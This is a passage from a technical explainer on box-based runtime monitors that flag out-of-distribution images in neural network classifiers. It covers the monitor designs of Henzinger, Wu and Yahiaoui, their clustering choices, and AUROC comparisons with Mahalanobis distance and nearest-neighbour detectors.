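| 100 | 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 87% |

### Boxes inside neural networks

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduced sets of boxes as a way to monitor neural networks. Their monitor flags images from classes that the network never learned. They build it as follows:

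1. Run the training images through the network and record the neuron values in one or more layers near the output.
2. Take the correctly classified images of each class and group their neuron values into clusters.
3. Draw a box around each cluster.
4. When the network classifies a new image, accept the result only if the neuron values lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class.

They add clusters until another one would barely tighten the grouping of the points. The usual setting left the ranges too narrow for German traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

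In another version, they also included test images of the known classes when drawing the boxes. This necessarily removed false alarms, since every such image was then inside a box. More usefully, the monitor often caught almost as many unfamiliar images as before, which suggests that the space just around the original boxes contained few of them.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried shapes they call octagons, which add limits on the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. Octagons in one layer caught fewer unfamiliar digits and raised more false alarms than ordinary boxes in four layers. The octagons took 121 seconds to run, and the boxes took 2 seconds. This comparison favours using more layers, but it doesn't show that boxes are better than octagons within the same layer.

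Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, proposed a way to measure how much of the overall box clustering removes. They divide the overall box into a grid and find the share of cells that the small boxes touch. In an example with five points and two clusters, the small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. This overstates the space they cover, which is only 12.5% of the overall box by area, because a box can touch a cell without filling it.

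Wu and colleagues then tested monitors on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The monitors missed many unfamiliar inputs when the boxes were large, and using more clusters greatly reduced the misses. In most cases, the monitors correctly accepted fewer ordinary digits only when the clusters became very small. They warn that a monitor with too many clusters overfits, and that a box around a single point is useless.

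### Counting the features out of range

With many features, a strict rule rejects too many ordinary inputs. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, instead give each input a score. For each box $c$ belonging to the predicted class, they count the features that are out of range and keep the lowest count:

$$s(x) = \min_c \, \#\{\,j : x_j < \ell_{cj} \ \text{or}\ x_j > u_{cj}\,\}.$$

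An alternative score adds up how far the features are out of range.

The features come from the network's second-to-last layer and from several of its convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns and produce a grid of values for each pattern. The features taken from each grid are its minimum, its maximum and the fraction of positions with a positive value.

They group the images using only these fractions, because clustering works poorly with too many features. They use complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. This discourages long, thin clusters and gives tighter boxes. By default, the number of clusters in a class is the square root of its number of training images.

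CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which gives about 70 boxes of roughly 70 images each. If a new image behaves like another member of its cluster, each feature has about a 2 in 71 chance of being out of range. On average, about 14 of the 512 features in the second-to-last layer will be out of range. A check that rejects an image for any out-of-range feature would therefore reject nearly every ordinary image, but counting those features can still separate ordinary images from images with far more of them.

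On CIFAR-10, using more clusters improved detection of both "near" unfamiliar images, which come from similar photograph collections, and "far" ones, which include digits and textures. On CIFAR-100, more clusters slightly worsened detection of near images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the default 22 boxes contain about 23 images each, and small samples give unreliable minimums and maximums.

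The shape of the clusters mattered too. Extra clusters made almost no difference with single linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of points. Single linkage tends to produce long clusters, and the boxes around them still contain a lot of empty space.

The next table compares the boxes with Mahalanobis distance and with distance to the nearest training images, which is closely related to density estimation. Both methods use the joint distribution more directly than the boxes do. The numbers are AUROC in percent. The second row averages the counts over all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each class.

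| Method | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near | ImageNet far | ImageNet near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, predicted class | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 75.5 |
| Boxes, weighted classes | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 71.1 |

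The weighted boxes match or beat both alternatives almost everywhere, but they aren't always the best detector. On ImageNet, SCALE, a method that adjusts the network's activations, reached 96.5 for far images and 81.4 for near ones.

The boxes' lead over nearest neighbours on the CIFAR collections seems to come mostly from using extra layers. With only the second-to-last layer, Yahiaoui and colleagues' boxes scored 92.5 for far images on CIFAR-10 and 83.5 on CIFAR-100, close to the nearest-neighbour results. Adding the extra layers raised both scores but lowered the score for near images on CIFAR-100 from 79.6 to 77.5.
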